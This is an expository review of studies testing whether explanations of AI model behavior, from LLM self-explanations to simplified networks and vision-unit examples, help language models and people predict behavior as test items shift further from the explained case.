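Mayne and colleagues deliberately kept the shift small. Six of their seven datasets are tables of records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who might quit, incomes and a bank's marketing calls. The seventh contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to kill one of two groups.

The explained model reads a description of one case, chooses between two answers and explains its choice. A recipient model receives the case, the answer and a second case, and predicts the explained model's answer for the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. For the tables, the second case is another record from the same table that differs from the first in one or two features (a Hamming distance of 1 or 2). For example, the second patient might be ten years older and have a different type of chest pain.

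The study covered 18 explained models and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each dataset, and averaged the results over five recipients. Explanations helped with all 18 models. These are six of them:

| Explained model | Control | With explanations | Explanation gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 points | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 8.1 points | 0.29 |
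| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 points | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 points | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 points | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 points | 0.28 |

Of all 18 models, Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalized gain, slightly above GPT-5.2, and Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest. Very small models explained themselves badly, but among larger models, size made little difference. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the recipients' mistakes.

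Results varied widely around the averages. Normalized gain was 0.43 on the diabetes data and only 0.06 on the car dilemmas. Explanations from Gemma 3 12B had a normalized gain of −0.30 on those dilemmas, so recipients would have been better off without the explanations.

Some of the gain came from recipients predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the explained model gave the same answer to both cases, recipients wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations, depending on the recipient, and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Explanations may therefore help partly by convincing recipients that a small difference between cases doesn't matter. That helps with close neighbors, but it would help less at larger shifts if answers changed more often there.

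The gain also shrank with better recipients. It was about 11 or 12 points for the three weaker ones and 5 for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The stronger recipients started from a higher control accuracy, but their normalized gains were lower too, at 0.24 and 0.23, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for the others. (The stronger recipients saw a smaller sample of the pairs.)

### Which feature changes matters more than how many

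In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved. The two dilemmas are about as similar as they could be, but the second answer shows that the stated principle can't be the whole rule.

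Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five recipients make the wrong prediction after reading it. For the ten models whose figures they list, this happened on 6% to 15% of pairs. They then checked which feature changes were associated with these failures. On the breast cancer data, failures were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. A difference in the tumor's degree of malignancy had no such effect, although malignancy influenced the models' answers more than any other feature. On the income data, changes in race, sex and age made no difference, while a change in education raised the failure rate.

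These pairs all differ by at most two features, so Hamming distance barely distinguishes them. A tester could learn more by building a separate series of increasing shifts for each feature than by counting how many features have changed.

The count isn't comparable between datasets either. The diabetes records have 8 features and the heart records 13, so a change of two features alters a quarter of one record and 15% of the other. Explanations nevertheless helped most on the diabetes data, where the step was proportionally the largest. (The datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that larger steps are better.)

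### Up to five changed features

In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues varied the maximum distance for one explained model. They had expected normalized gain to fall with distance, and it fell steadily as the limit rose from one changed feature to three and then to five. This is the most direct evidence on how distance affects the value of a language model's explanations.

The sets overlap, so it is hard to say how fast the value declines. The set with a limit of five changed features also includes cases that differ in only one. Suppose normalized gain is 0.40 for cases with one to four changed features and zero for cases with five. If each distance supplies the same number of cases and the control's accuracy is constant, the set with a limit of five still averages 0.32, so a complete loss of gain at five changes would look like a small decline. Separate sets for exactly one, two, three, four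 and five changes would avoid this.

The choice of original cases can also affect the result. In the main study, Mayne and colleagues skipped any record with fewer than ten neighbors within the limit. Under the same rule, a limit of one feature would keep only records with at least ten neighbors that differ in at most one feature, and these tend to be common types of patient or employee. Higher limits would let in more unusual records. An experiment that increases the shift in steps should use the same original cases at every step, so that a change in the cases can't affect the result.

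The cause of the decline is also unclear. An explanation of one patient's diagnosis might mention her chest pain and age but leave out her blood pressure because it was normal. The more features change, the more likely it is that the explanation left out at least one of them. Whether the omission is a flaw in the explanation depends on how long the tester allows explanations to be, as with the answerability ceiling.

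Other changes to the test had a larger effect than would be expected from adding a few features. Mayne and colleagues also tried questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent, and had a language model write the related questions. Normalized gain was 0.09 for Qwen3-32B and 0.03 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 0.35 for both in the main study. Both the subject and the method of making the related questions changed, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

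Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from ordinary self-explanations by Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model. They used five recipients and a variety of examples of model behavior instead of tables. The result for Qwen3-8B contrasts with the normalized gain of 0.29 above, and they suggest that the different mix of tasks may be responsible. When they trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weak recipients but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

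### Simplified models that stop matching the original

Researchers often simplify a neural network before studying how it works inside. They might keep only the main patterns in its internal numbers, find that these make sense, and conclude that they understand what the network does. The simplified network is then a kind of explanation, which they can test without a recipient by running it in place of the original and counting how often the two give the same answer.

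Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested explanations at several levels of shift in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, using 20 types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. It does this with attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position and draws information from the best matches.

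The researchers simplified this mechanism in three ways: cutting the lists from 32 numbers to as few as four, grouping the lists into clusters and replacing each list with its cluster's average, or making the model attend only to the single best match. They fitted the first two methods to a sample of training strings, while the third needs no data.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Shorter or clustered lists | Single best match |
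|---|---|---|---|
| New strings in a familiar pattern of opening and closing | 100% | Nearly always the same answer | Close match |
| Unfamiliar patterns | Nearly 100% | Often a different answer | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Often a different answer | Diverges, with slightly higher accuracy |

With four numbers per list, the simplified model agreed with the original almost perfectly on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still made almost no mistakes but the simplified model made more, so anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalized.

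When the simplified model made errors, it tended to pick a bracket whose position was off by an even number, because the shortened lists still recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but recorded the exact depth only imprecisely. In the short strings of the first test, knowing whether the depth was odd or even was enough to find the right bracket. Relying on that information is a surrogate rule in the sense used here, and it came from an ordinary method of simplification without anyone choosing it.

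Attending only to the best match is a positive control on the unfamiliar patterns. That simplification still matches the original there, so a simple account of the model's behavior on those strings exists, and the other two methods failed to capture it. But it fails on deeper nesting, where the original often makes mistakes because it pays too much attention to other brackets. The simplification removes that flaw and so overestimates how well the original performs. Tests that stopped at unfamiliar patterns would have missed this failure.

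### The bottom rung of the bracket ladder

The test on familiar patterns also involves a shift, because its strings are all short, with a maximum length of 30. There are 42 ways to arrange ten opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types, but over nine million ways to arrange 30, so a long string almost never repeats a pattern from training. To separate the effect of length from the effect of unfamiliar patterns, Friedman and colleagues split the strings with unfamiliar patterns into those of length up to 32 and those that are longer.

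They also drew an unfiltered set of new strings from the same process as the training strings. Almost all had unfamiliar patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with unfamiliar patterns. So the shortened and clustered lists fail on ordinary new strings, even without a distribution shift. They looked good at first because the first test consisted of unusually short and easy strings.

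This matters for the unshifted test that begins any series of increasing shifts. If the tester selects its items because they look familiar, the test can be too easy, and a drop in performance at the next step will look like an effect of the shift.

The results on computer code are a cleaner test of shift. Friedman and colleagues trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention component at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified versions agreed with it more often in new Java functions than in JavaScript, PHP and Go functions. The gap was largest for tasks that need an exact match, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. In the worst case, simplifying one component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language.

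Deeper nesting broke every simplification on the bracket strings but produced no visible gap on Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket. In another experiment, with simple commands such as "turn thrice", using a verb in new combinations also produced no gap, and longer sequences produced only a small one. Whether a given kind of shift exposes a flaw can therefore depend on the task.

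### Checking whether a low score was avoidable

If recipients fail at a distant step and there is no positive control, the tester can still check whether the items were learnable by training someone on items from that step.

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, ran such a check, although with trained forecasters instead of explanations. A forecaster reads one question, along with the reasoning and answer that a language model produced for it. One version predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the question, and another predicts how likely the model is to repeat its answer. The researchers trained forecasters on two collections of questions and tested them on a third, then gave them a short period of extra training on the third. The scores are rank correlations with the model's actual behavior, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no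 better than chance:

| New collection | Dependence on parts, before | After extra training | Repeating the answer, before | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS (claims to check against Wikipedia) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| RuleTaker (artificial logic problems) | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| TreeCut (mathematical word problems) | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The forecaster first scored 0.01 on RuleTaker because the questions were new to it, not because the behavior was unpredictable. Extra training raised the score to 0.44. On TreeCut, the ability to predict repeated answers stayed low even after training. The information may be missing, or the training may have been too short, so the check can prove that items are predictable but can't rule it out.

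Levy and colleagues also tried a smaller step. They trained forecasters on three parts of FEVEROUS and tested them on a fourth, which contains claims about numbers. The score for dependence on parts was 0.57, lower than the 0.65 on TreeCut, which is a completely different collection. Correlations on different sets of questions are not strictly comparable, but the result is another reason not to assume that a step that looks larger will be harder.

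### The case for near items and the case for far ones

Mills and colleagues built a shift into ALMANACS because recipients can predict nearby items by interpolation. A recipient given the lending model's approvals of applicants with debts of 20% and 22% can guess the decision at 21% without any explanation. A test with such items can't show whether an explanation conveyed anything. Mayne and colleagues want near items because distant ones, like the question about the dollar bill, may test knowledge that the explanation doesn't include.

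The two arguments fit different designs. An ALMANACS recipient sees ten similar questions chosen from 500, with the model's answer to each, so it can interpolate between them. A recipient in the study by Mayne and colleagues sees one case. It can copy that answer or reason from it, but it has no second case to interpolate toward. Control accuracy in that study was 64% to 75%, which left a lot of room for explanations to help, even at a distance of one or two features. The danger of interpolation therefore grows with the number of teaching items, so a test with 500 examples may need a shift that would be pointless with one.

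A related weakness of near items is that other models' explanations help with them almost as much as a model's own. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes achieved between 88% and 95% of the normalized gain from self-explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 0.32 with other models' explanations and 0.36 with the models' own. The difference was statistically significant for every family, which suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack. The substitutes may have done so well because the models judge these cases in similar ways, or because any sensible argument for an answer helps with close neighbors. Repeating the substitution at larger distances would help to decide between these possibilities. If other models' explanations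 lost their value sooner than self-explanations, distant items would be the better test of whether a model's explanations reflect knowledge of its own rule.

Choosing pairs that the model answers differently also makes near items more demanding. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* notes that questions that keep the original wording but change the model's answer are more informative than paraphrases. In lending, that means comparing 13 months in a job with 11.

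The same paper shows how a gain on related questions can mislead when recipients are allowed to abstain. In one condition, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy across all questions from 48% to 71%, but its answers did not become more reliable; it just answered more often. The share of questions it answered rose from 62% to 94%, while its accuracy on those went from 77% to 76%.

Missing knowledge can't be the whole reason for failures on distant items. A simplified model has no recipient who might lack a fact about the world, yet the simplified bracket and code models still diverged from the originals. The film questions that networks failed in 2019 were answerable. One of the three simplifications matched the original at every step except the deepest, so a test that stopped earlier would have missed its flaw.

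Mayne and colleagues' argument remains plausible for explanations of single cases, and it fits the fall in gain between one and five changed features. The gain would also fall if the explanations conveyed a surrogate rule, since more changes give the surrogate more chances to fail. To tell these apart, a tester could replace the explained model with a known rule, such as the lending policy, and repeat the test at each number of changes with a good explanation of each case. If readers of that explanation also lose accuracy at five changes, the cause is distance from the explained case; otherwise it is the language models' explanations.

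## Experiments with people as recipients

Most explanations are meant for people, so results with language models matter mainly as a guide to how people would do. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested 3,888 crowdworkers under a deliberate distribution shift.

### Young defendants and short biographies

Participants tried to give the correct answer, not to predict the AI's output. In one task, they judged whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher.

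Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each task. The training data excluded defendants under 25 for the first task, defendants under 26 for the second, and biographies shorter than 281 characters for the third. For each task, the researchers then drew 180 new items of the kind included in training and 180 of the excluded kind. Accuracy was about 10 points lower on the young defendants and about 7 points lower on the short biographies.

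Each participant studied a few examples and then answered ten items of each kind. Some participants saw explanations only while studying, some saw them throughout, and some never saw any. Static explanations colored the features or words that counted for or against the AI's prediction. Interactive ones also let participants edit a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed.

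These are the accuracies of participants who had no help, and of the AI on the same items:

| Task | People, familiar items | People, shifted items | AI, familiar items | AI, shifted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

The young defendants were harder for both people and the AI, but the short biographies were easier for people. Without this control, a tester could have wrongly attributed a five-point drop on young defendants, or a five-point rise on short biographies, to the explanations.

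On the two crime tasks, no form of explanation significantly changed accuracy on either kind of item. On the profession task, participants generally did better when the explanations stayed on screen during the test. But the AI's predictions were on screen too, and the AI was much better at this task than people, so participants could have improved just by copying its predictions.

The participants who saw explanations only while studying are the closest match to recipients who have to answer alone. Liu and colleagues report no significant advantage for them on any task. With 2,160 answers per group on each kind of item, a gain of five or six points would probably have shown up. The comparison also favored the explanations, because the group without them studied only two examples instead of five or six. So there was no clear gain on familiar items that the shift could have removed.

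Interactive explanations were more popular than static ones on the crime tasks, but they didn't make participants more accurate. On the reoffending task, participants who used interactive explanations were more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced their own predictions.

### A split chosen to lower the AI's accuracy

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether people can compensate for an AI working on unfamiliar data, so they looked for a split that would lower the AI's performance. They rejected a split by gender on the release task because the AI lost only one point. Among the age splits, they kept the one with the largest drop. That is reasonable for their purpose, but we can't infer from the size of that drop how much a typical shift of this kind lowers performance.

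They also drew the test items with five different random seeds and kept the draw on which the AI's accuracy fell most. With 180 items of each kind, the drop on the crime tasks has a standard deviation of about five points across draws. The largest of five independent draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so this choice alone would add about six points to a drop of about ten. On the profession task, it would add nearly five points to a drop of about seven. The AI's drop on the release task was indeed smaller in the full test set, according to the paper's appendix.

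This selection also makes people look more robust than they may be, because the researchers picked items on which the AI happened to do badly, without regard to how people did on them. The comparison would have been fairer if they had chosen the items at random, or chosen them with one classifier and measured the drop with another.

Another difficulty is that the AI's errors change along with the items. The study's main measure is the participants' accuracy minus the AI's. Among people who had no help on the release task, this difference rose from −7.5 points on familiar items to +0.9 on shifted ones. It rose because the AI's accuracy fell by more than thirteen points, while the participants' fell by five.

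Participants also agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on the young defendants in the release task. The same difference appeared among participants who never saw the AI's predictions, so at least some of it must come from a change in which items the AI gets wrong. The paper suggests that people may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, but this could explain at most part of the difference.

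It is also unclear how large the shift was for the participants. A classifier may be trained on no defendants under 25, but every crowdworker has known people of that age. To test explanations, the tester has to measure the shift from what the recipients have seen, including what they knew before the experiment.

### Follow-up questions that are too easy or too open

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth varied the type of probe item. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. In the first phase, participants saw a starter question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

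Language models wrote three of the seven sets of follow-ups freely. The other four sets used specific kinds of edits, such as replacing a key word or adding a relevant fact. One kind changed a condition, for example by asking whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 meters higher.

The table shows how accurate people were on each set. Text distance is the number of words added, removed or replaced, relative to the length of the question. The next column gives the share of follow-ups to which the explained model gave a different answer than to the starter question. (Both of these describe the study's full collection of questions, of which people saw only a part.)

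| Type of follow-up | Text distance | Answer changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker wording ("some" for "all") | 0.18 | 39.7% | 82% | 84% | 2 points |
| Different key word | 0.20 | 40.1% | 76% | 80% | 4 points |
| Added facts | 1.26 | 34.9% | 76% | 82% | 6 points |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 0.63 | 51.7% | 58% | 58% | 0 points |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 49.7% | 56% | 54% | −2 points |
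| Written by GPT-4 | 0.71 | 52.5% | 46% | 47% | 1 point |
| Changed condition | 1.48 | 53.4% | 36% | 40% | 4 points |
| All | | | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2 points |

Text distance is a poor measure of difficulty here. Questions with added facts are the second furthest from the originals, yet people predicted the model's answers well even before they saw an explanation. Their accuracy was much more closely related to how often the model changed its first answer, and they did badly where the model did so often.

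The overall gain of two points was 14 more correct answers out of 700. If the explanations changed whether people were right on 15% of the questions, the 95% margin of error would be about three points, so the gain could be due to chance. The differences between types are even less certain, because each type had only 100 answers. Confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Anyone who had only asked people how well they understood the model would have concluded that the explanations worked very well.

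Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction, and Hong and Roth use these notes to explain the small gain. Some follow-ups were so similar to the starter question that people predicted the same answer again and were usually right. The explanation agreed with their guess, but there were few errors for it to correct.

Other follow-ups were underspecified because they changed something the explanation didn't cover. For example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley. Its explanation mentioned the Oscars' shape and weight, and the damage the game would do to them. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to the right size, shape and weight. This removes the first objection but not the second, and the explanation doesn't indicate which one decides the answer.

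Trivial follow-ups are therefore too close to the starter question to test the explanation, and underspecified ones lower the answerability ceiling. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. For example, one participant read that programs provide free or reduced-price school lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer to whether students are guaranteed lunch.

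Explanations could also mislead participants. One participant predicted the model's answer about police work correctly before reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant then took the explanation to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

### Predicting what activates a unit

In research on vision networks, one test for people increases the distance in several steps. A vision network has many small components, called units, and each unit responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. Researchers often explain a unit by showing images that activate it strongly.

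Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much example images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the reference images were ordinary photographs and 82% when a program had generated them to activate the unit as much as possible. Without reference images, participants did little better than guessing.

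The gain of around 40 points is far larger than any gain for people in the other two studies, but this test was much easier. The reference images stayed on screen, and the researchers chose test photographs with extreme activations so that people could do as well as possible. They warn that the result may not hold for less extreme photographs.

A computer program can also do well on this test without knowing anything about the unit except its reference images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, calculate for each of the two test photographs:

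match = (mean similarity to the strongly activating references) − (mean similarity to the weakly activating references)

The program favors the photograph with the better match. Its scores correlated with people's average scores at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Random variation in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82 across units. This shows that comparing appearances is enough to score high on the test, without any deeper understanding of the unit, but it doesn't prove that this is all people do.

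### Whether less extreme images are shifted or just harder

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that people answered correctly about 80% of the time across nine networks in the easiest version of the experiment, with ordinary photographs as references. For two of the networks, they then made the test photographs less extreme, taking them from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation, and left the reference images unchanged.

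Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, and with generated reference images it fell close to chance. The researchers left those images out of the later steps because scores with them were already fairly low in the easiest version. The size of a unit's drop had little to do with its starting score, so a unit that scored high in the easiest version could still become hard to understand.

Each step does two things at once. It moves the test photographs further from the reference images, which is a shift. It also brings the two test photographs closer to each other in activation, which makes the choice harder even for someone who understands the unit. If activations followed a bell curve and both photographs moved inward by the same amount, the gap between them would shrink like this:

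| Version | Gap between the two photographs, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Most extreme | about 7.1 |
| 99th percentile | 4.7 |
| 95th percentile | 3.3 |
| 85th percentile | 2.1 |

The first figure assumes about a million photographs and takes into account that the most extreme ones served as references. On this scale, the step from the most extreme photographs to the 99th percentile is almost twice as large as either of the later steps, although it looks tiny in percentiles. The sharp drop at the start is therefore weaker evidence of a fragile explanation than it seems.

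Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder versions are fair. They found that the distribution of a unit's activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, so they expect the unit to respond to similar features throughout. If the strongest activations had formed a separate group, the reference images might have shown a different kind of behavior from the test photographs.

But a smooth curve doesn't rule out a surrogate rule. The paper mentions that the photographs that most strongly activate a feather detector would probably show birds. Someone who sees nine of them may reasonably conclude that the unit detects birds. That rule works on those photographs, but it could fail on a photograph of a feather duster that activates the unit moderately, even if the activation curve is smooth from the birds to the duster.

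The usual no-explanation control can't separate the effect of shift from the effect of difficulty here. People without reference images already score close to chance on the easiest photographs, so their accuracy can barely fall when the photographs get harder. A better comparison would be a group whose reference images come from the same percentile as the test photographs. If this group did well at the 95th percentile, the task would be possible, and the original references would explain the poor accuracy. If it also did badly, the two photographs would probably be too similar in activation, although less extreme references might also be less informative.

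### Distance in time, place and purpose

All these studies define distance by some property of the items. Psychologists who study learning define it more broadly. They use the term "transfer" for applying what someone has learned in a new situation. Transfer is near when the new situation is very similar to the original and far when the two seem unrelated.

After a century of research, they still disagreed about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that this is because researchers had been comparing different things under one name. They replace the single distance with nine dimensions. Six of these describe the context:

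| Dimension | A small change in the lending test | A large change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | From car loans to home loans | From loans to insurance |
| Physical setting | Another room in the same laboratory | A bank counter |
| Time | Later in the same session | A month later |
| Purpose | Another quiz | Advice to a real applicant |
| Social setting | Alone again | In a committee |
| Format | A different written form | A spoken interview |

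The other three, which concern what people transfer, are the type of skill, how the tester measures a change in performance, and how much people have to remember for themselves.

A test can therefore be near on one dimension and far on another. Testing people on recent hires a minute after the lesson and testing them on familiar applicants a month after it both shift the probe set, but there is no basis for calling either shift larger. Barnett and Ceci conclude that it is misguided to give a single estimate of how well far transfer works. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but critical conditions for many key questions remain untested.

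Dinsmore et al. (2014) cite a review of transfer studies from 2003 to 2009 that found researchers often didn't define transfer. AI researchers can easily make the same mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures the usefulness of an explanation by people's explanation gain on held-out cases, but its formula doesn't specify how those cases should differ from the earlier ones.

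The experiments with people cover only a small part of the table. The median participant in the study by Liu and colleagues finished the whole study, including the lesson and the test, in under ten minutes. People may forget something in that time, but so short a study can't show whether an explanation is still useful the following week.

Whether people have to remember the explanation may matter as much as the choice of test items. The largest gain came from reference images that participants could look at while they answered, and explanations that people had to remember produced no clear gain. The tasks were too different to attribute this to memory, but a tester can check by showing half of the recipients the explanation again during the test.

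After a delay, people may also fail because they have forgotten the explanation, a problem that a language model with the explanation in its prompt doesn't have. If readers of Explanation B approve recent hires a month later, they may have forgotten the employment condition. The tester can check by asking them to state the rule, or by testing one group on the recent hires immediately and another a month later. If only the second group fails, the items aren't the problem. The control recipients need the same delay, because they also forget what they learned from the teaching items.

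### Where people and models agree

People and language models both often gain little from explanations of individual cases. Neither GPT-4 nor the ten human annotators clearly benefited from them on ALMANACS, and the crowdworkers' results on the crime tasks were similar.

The models in the study by Hong and Roth seem to contradict this at first. When GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised its accuracy by about 17 points on average, compared with two points for people. But most of this came from declining fewer questions, as with GPT-3.5, whereas people always had to guess. On the questions that GPT-4.1 chose to answer, its accuracy rose by less than three points. (The additional questions may have been harder, so this figure could understate the improvement.)

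The items that are easy for people and for models can differ even when their average gains are similar. GPT-3.5's predictions matched people's on about 60% of questions and GPT-4.1's on about 57%, compared with the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers. A tester therefore can't assume that questions that are trivial or underspecified for a language model are also that way for people.

The image-similarity program's results matched people's much more closely, but its task could be done by comparing appearances. Other automatic measures have done worse. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared machine-based scores for explanations with the results of experiments on people and found that the scores didn't represent what matters to people. Testers who use a model to choose the steps of a shift ladder should therefore try some items from every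 step on people, including the steps that the model handles well.
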